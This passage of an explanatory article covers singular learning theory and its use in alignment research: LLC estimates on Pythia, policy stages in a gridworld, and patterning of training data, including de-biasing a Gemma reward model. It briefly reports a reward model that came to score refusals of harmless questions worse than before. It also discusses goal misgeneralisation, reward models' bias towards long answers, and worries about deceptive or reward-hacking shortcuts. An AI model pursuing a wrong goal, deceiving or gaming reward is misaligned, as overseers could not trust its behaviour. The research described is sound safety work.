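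The stages in which the LLC falls are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the Bayesian transitions described in the first section, the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, so it is consistent with the formula, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical explanation an open problem. They conjecture that in the regression model, part of the fall occurs because the normalisation weights collapse, which makes the output insensitive to many other parameters.

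### Compression as a check on larger models

Urdshals and colleagues looked for a check that would work on models far too large for exact calculation. If a solution leaves its parameters a lot of freedom, storing them less precisely should do little harm. They argue that each parameter needs about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the acceptable rise in loss.

They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints, using models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more values. For each model, a straight line fitted this relationship within a range of checkpoints, accounting for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). Compressing the weight matrices into products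 of smaller ones gave a looser relationship, and for the largest model it levelled off late in training.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the LLC estimates and the number of values needed both rise during training. Plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves, and any quantity that grows steadily over training could fit about as well. The formula also doesn't explain how many bits the models need. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1 and λ/d is at most 1/2, so the main term is at most half a bit per parameter, which is less than the rounding scheme uses. The formula describes the limit of small ε, and 0.5 is a large rise in loss for a language model.

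Urdshals and colleagues present the result as an independent check that the estimates capture something about complexity. They also list "serious problems" with current practice. The estimates may be systematically biased, they depend on the settings, and some conditions in the theorems about SGLD don't hold for all neural networks. For models with a billion parameters or more, they used four chains of 100 steps. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end GPU.

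### The test in Pythia-1B

None of this shows whether the geometry corresponds to particular mechanisms inside a large model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested that in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, using all 154 published checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately.

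George Wang and colleagues developed the refined LLC, which measures one component of a model at a time. It varies only that component's weights during sampling, and it can also measure the loss on a different set of data. According to Ji and colleagues, it separates the roles of attention heads in models whose mechanisms researchers already know.

Ji and colleagues therefore needed a known mechanism. They chose bracket matching, in which the model must close nested brackets in the right order. By intervening on the network, without using geometry, they identified a circuit of 26 components. These encode the tokens, track the open brackets, read off the required type, convert it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction. To test the circuit, they removed the directions in the model's activations that record the open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the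 same number of random directions hardly changed it.

For each component, they compared the trace of the Fisher matrix, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, with the component's causal effect, which is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. Changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, after controlling for loss, weight size and training step.

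Most of this association is a trend shared by the whole model. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median causal effect of all the components gives almost the same correlation, 0.50. The trace also measures total curvature, whereas λ counts constrained directions. Ji and colleagues also computed a count of directions, which is closer to λ. Changes in this count correlated with changes in causal effect at 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. They attribute the low correlation inside the circuit to components growing stronger along directions the data already constrain, which adds curvature without adding constrained directions.

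At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. The study covers one model and one synthetic task, so neither figure is much evidence about other mechanisms.

The measurements also bear on whether the theory adds anything to curvature. When Ji and colleagues restricted their samples to a region where the model's predictions barely change, the first correction beyond a quadratic loss typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate. The count of directions also kept growing as they raised the inverse temperature, never settling on a single value that one could call λ, because no gap separates steep directions from flat ones. The lack of a gap is close to Vaintrob's objection about real weight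 matrices.

### What this implies for earlier estimates

Standard SGLD left that region. Ji and colleagues ran it with the settings of the reference software on five components and on the full model, each at four checkpoints, for 24 cases in total. By the end of a chain, the typical weight had moved by about three or seven times its normal size, depending on the step size. In every setting, all 48 chains ended outside the region, and the estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

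Noise accounts for the distance, since it alone moves each weight by about √(ηs) after s steps of size η. With η = 10⁻⁵ and 160 steps, that is 0.04, which is large because the weights are small. Holding the chain close enough would require a γ of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the reference settings. At that strength, the gradient of the loss hardly affects the samples, which follow the bell curve that the penalty term defines around the checkpoint. Such samples still give the average curvature nearby, but they don't reveal the low-loss directions that λ is supposed to count.

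The same calculation shows why the estimator's success on deep linear networks, its main test, doesn't guarantee success here. Noise moved the weights of those networks by only about 0.03 to 0.07 over a whole chain, compared with a typical weight of about 1, whereas Ji and colleagues found large movements.

The results from Ji and colleagues don't transfer directly to the compression study. Urdshals and colleagues used a version of SGLD that rescales the steps for each weight, so their chains may have moved less. They also measured the loss on the kind of text the models had trained on, whereas Ji and colleagues used brackets, which Pythia-1B completes correctly only about 60% of the time. A chain could therefore easily reach settings with a lower loss and produce a negative estimate. But if the chains in the compression study did move far, their estimates reflect how the loss responds to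 large disturbances. Rounding every weight is also a disturbance, so the estimates could track compressibility without being close to λ.

This problem affects Hoogland and colleagues' stages less, because they are based on when the estimate changes and on separate measurements of what the model has learned. The stages could remain useful even if the estimates are far from the true λ. The problem matters more for the claim that the curve measures degeneracy in Watanabe's sense, because nobody has exact values of λ for these transformers.

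## Using the theory to predict and steer what training selects

Even imperfect estimates would help with safety if they let researchers foresee or change what a network learns. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that AI alignment, getting an AI system to try to do what people want, depends on this ability. Networks with the same training loss can behave differently on new inputs because they compute their answers differently. Developers can test only some inputs in advance, so good test results don't establish how a model will act on the rest. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, which affects a model's internal structure only indirectly. Developers therefore need to know how data shapes structure and how structure determines behaviour on new inputs.

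The argument grew out of developmental interpretability, a 2023 research agenda for studying a network's internal structure by tracking how it forms in stages during training. Its proponents founded Timaeus that year. The previous section's work on stages in small transformers is part of this agenda. By 2025 the aim had widened to include shaping a network's structure by choosing its training data.

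Singular learning theory raises the worry that, even if the aligned behaviour is the single best solution on the training data, a shortcut that fits slightly worse but has a lower λ can dominate the posterior until the dataset is large enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect such shortcuts because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a rule of thumb that satisfies most training examples may need fewer effective parameters.

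That is a reason to expect misaligned solutions to have lower λ, but it isn't a measurement. A bias towards low λ can also help by favouring solutions that generalise. In one of the paper's examples, transformers trained on linear regression first approached a solution that generalised and later moved to one that memorised. The first solution had the lower estimated λ.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer two objections to the whole approach. The first is that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for making AI more capable. They reply that engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed steam engines to extreme pressures. The second is that nobody may be able to understand large networks well enough. They concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but think interpretability research has made enough progress to justify trying.

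### Predicting the order in which policies appear

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. Those actions determine which data the agent sees, so Watanabe's theorems don't apply directly, because they assume independent samples from a fixed distribution. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theorems to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the average reward of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions).

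The posterior weight of a parameter setting w becomes its prior weight times e^(−nG(w)), where G(w) is the regret estimated from n recorded episodes. Other policies may have produced those episodes, so the estimate weights each episode by how likely the policy at w was to produce it, relative to the policy that did. The paper proves that the free energy formula still holds with regret in place of loss. As n grows, the posterior should therefore shift from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

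The theorem also requires that no episode's total reward exceed the best policy's expected total from the same starting point. Otherwise, a few lucky episodes could make a gamble look better than the best policy. The condition holds in environments without randomness, provided the network can represent an optimal policy. The January 2026 version of the paper stated the condition incorrectly, and a later revision corrected it.

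The researchers tested the predicted order in an 11-by-11 grid where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Faster routes earned more reward. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. Over 25 training runs, they found three policies, which always appeared in the same order.

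| Policy, in order of appearance | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each change of policy, regret dropped sharply and the LLC estimate jumped. The second policy shows goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. If training stopped there, the mouse would do perfectly whenever the cheese was in the corner but miss it in many other places. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the network never learned to look for it.

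During the last phase, the LLC estimate slowly fell while the policy and the regret hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The January version made the stronger claim that the LLC could detect the transitions even on states where the policies performed equally well, but the revision drops this claim from its abstract and main text.

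This experiment supports the predicted order, but only in a small network and under settings the researchers chose because most runs showed both transitions. With a weaker penalty for slow routes, training skipped the corner policy in some settings. The experiment doesn't test when the posterior should switch, and the theory leaves that partly open because the scale of rewards is arbitrary. With the mean estimates above and a regret gap of 0.1, the posterior would move from the first policy to the second at about 8,900 episodes. Multiplying all rewards by ten would reduce this to about 630 without changing the best policy. The researchers could predict when SGD would make that transition to within about 9%, but they did this by fitting a line to the training settings, without using λ.

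### Susceptibilities and patterning

Steering training requires knowing how a change in the data would affect the network. A susceptibility measures how much the posterior average of a quantity changes when the training data shift slightly. The quantity might be the loss on a set of test questions, or the excess loss when only one attention head's weights vary.

Researchers can estimate susceptibilities without retraining. They use SGLD to sample parameter settings near the trained network, then record the chosen quantity φ and the loss ℓ on a training example for each sample. The susceptibility of φ to that example is

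χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where L is the average training loss. Suppose the samples with an unusually low loss on the example also tend to have a low φ. Giving the example more weight makes those settings more probable, so the average of φ falls. The same samples give the predicted effect of every training example.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run this calculation backwards. If Δh is a small change to the data and Δμ is the resulting change in structure, then, apart from a constant factor,

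Δμ = χΔh

Here χ is a matrix with a row for each structure and a column for each type of data. Take χ = [[2, 0.5], [0, 1]], and suppose we want to raise structure 2 by 0.1 while holding structure 1 fixed. Only the second type of data affects structure 2, so its share must rise by 0.1. This would also raise structure 1 by 0.05, so the share of the first type must fall by 0.025 to cancel that. The required change in the data is therefore Δh = (−0.025, 0.1).

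Real datasets have far more examples than measured structures, so many different changes to the data would work. Patterning uses the pseudoinverse of χ to pick the smallest one. The equation is accurate only for small changes, which matters most for structures that respond weakly to the data. Moving a structure that responds a hundredth as strongly by the same amount takes a change a hundred times as large, and the linear prediction may no longer hold.

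The covariance formula is a standard result about posteriors and doesn't depend on degeneracy, so success at patterning isn't automatically evidence that training favours low λ. Singular learning theory adds λ as one of the quantities to steer, and proofs that susceptibility estimates converge in singular models.

It is also hard to check whether susceptibilities reveal internal structure, because nobody knows the full structure of a trained network. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) instead studied 38,019 simple five-state machines whose workings they knew exactly. The machines all give the same answers on a set of test strings, but in some, accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states, while in others they share states.

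Snikkers and colleagues proved that this separation gives two blocks of the susceptibility matrix a rank of at most 2, meaning that every row in each block is a combination of two patterns. In their estimates, only the machines with separate paths had this structure. The safety argument describes the same situation, in which systems pass the same tests but work differently inside. However, the machines are tiny, and the proof relies on properties that trained networks may lack.

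### Steering small transformers

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the formation of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They used the 3-million-parameter language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages, and measured the susceptibility of each of its 16 heads to each token in a large sample of training text. One of the main patterns in these measurements picked out tokens that complete a repeated sequence, such as "cat" when "the cat" appears a second time.

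They then trained new models in which these tokens counted for zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in the loss, with four models for each weighting. At zero weight, induction heads almost completely failed to form. At double and quadruple weight, they formed earlier and more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, and those with quadruple weights often had three.

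The direction of these effects was predictable from what induction heads do, so the more informative result is that susceptibilities identified the right tokens. Removing those tokens also changed how the heads responded to word endings and numbers, so the intervention wasn't perfectly targeted. The experiment shows that the method could increase capabilities, because induction heads help a model use earlier text.

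The second experiment used λ directly. The task was to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. Wang and Murfet excluded from the training data every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A network could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. The excluded sequences show which rule it learned, because a network that only counts accepts them all.

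If both rules fit the data perfectly, the theory predicts that raising one rule's λ should make training select the other. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for examples that affected one rule's λ much more than the other's. They found two types of example, generated more of each, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Intended effect | Observed effect on LLC estimates | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
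|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | — | 31.0% |
| More sequences that are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| More sequences with nearly equal counts but badly wrong nesting | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 49.7% |

In the second row, every network learned to count. In the third, more networks learned nesting, as intended, but the LLC estimates moved unexpectedly. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation.

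This is more direct evidence that λ affects what SGD selects than the earlier observations of λ changing during training, because here the researchers intervened by adding examples. Both rules classify all the added examples identically, so the examples don't simply tell the network which rule is right. But SGD might be responding to other clues in the examples, whatever their effect on λ. A sequence with two extra closing brackets at the end gives the network practice in counting, while one with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and obvious nesting errors makes nesting the easier clue.

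The method also needed trained examples of both solutions. To apply it to deception in the same way, researchers would need a deceptive model as well as an honest one, or some other measurement that distinguishes them. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the quantities they steer and safety needs more study.

### Removing style bias from a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They trained it as a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce the ones people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. In public preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred 56–63% of the time, and training turns this mild imbalance into a strong bias.

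Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. In Easy comparisons the right answer is more elaborate in style, in Normal comparisons the styles match, and in Hard comparisons the wrong answer is more elaborate. They estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each group. They then calculated weights for the pairs, intended to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on the other two, and retrained the model from the start. In a second version, they set a separate target for each group in each of five subjects, 15 in all.

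| Accuracy (%), mean of five runs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the original model did worse than chance on Hard. The three-target version gained 14.2 points there but lost almost as much on Easy, as one would expect from removing a bias that helps on Easy and hurts on Hard. The gain on Hard was also uneven, with accuracy rising from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat but only from 29.1% to 29.4% for code.

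The comparisons with other methods are mixed.

- Weighting pairs by length alone did far worse. It pushed accuracy on Hard above accuracy on Easy and cost much more on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.
- SteerRM, which suppresses a reward model's internal formatting features without retraining, gained up to 10.3 points on Hard, or 13.2 when its developers used RM-Bench samples to find the features. Those results are for other models, so the comparison is loose.
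- Better data can achieve much more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a collection of 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5% on Hard. Wang and colleagues point out that such data are expensive, and that developers could combine the two approaches.

Wang and colleagues took their targets from RM-Bench and also used it as the main test, so improvement on it is weak evidence that bias fell more generally. RewardBench 2 is a better check, though they also consulted it when choosing the targets. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell in both versions.

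As a side effect, the three-target version became much less accurate on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Its accuracy on these questions in Easy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs that rank a long answer above a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Retraining with their weights reset to 1 removed about two-thirds of the damage and kept the gain on Hard. It is useful to be able to trace a fault to particular training examples and confirm the cause by retraining, even if patterning doesn't beat other methods.

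Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, but other models could reuse the weights. The three-target weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

It is hard to credit the result to singular learning theory because the shifts were far too large for the linear approximation. The requested changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues also found that 5.3% of the weights came out negative, and handled these by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They treat the equation as a guide to the direction of the change, and its success with shifts this large as an experimental finding.

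Second, the sampling stayed very close to the trained model. With a localisation strength of 50,000 and nβ = 300, a direction needs a curvature of about 167 before the loss constrains the samples as much as the localisation penalty does. In flatter directions the samples mostly reflect the penalty, and a susceptibility is then roughly proportional to the similarity between the gradients of the training example's loss and the benchmark loss. Simpler methods of tracing behaviour to training data also use gradients, and Wang and colleagues report no experimental comparison with them. They also targeted benchmark losses, not λ or any internal structure.

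Style bias is easy to specify because a benchmark can vary style while keeping the content fixed. Wang and colleagues expect flattery and reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways) to be harder to specify because they are more entangled with signs of real quality.

### One bet among several

In June 2026, staff from Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Its founders include Murfet and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. They want principled reasons to expect an AI system that behaves well in training to also behave well in situations developers can't control.

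The founders say singular learning theory might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training) "but not the settings for those knobs" (what the behaviour should be). They hope the settings will come from scalable oversight, meaning methods for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, such as having the systems debate each other. Interventions in training can also serve other purposes, as the induction experiment showed. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after reviewing work for possible misuse.

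Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has granted Resolution $160 million. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The money supports several lines of research, and the founders say all of them could fail. They have listed five areas: learning theory (which includes singular learning theory), scalable oversight, game theory, mechanistic estimates of models' knowledge, and the study of model personas.
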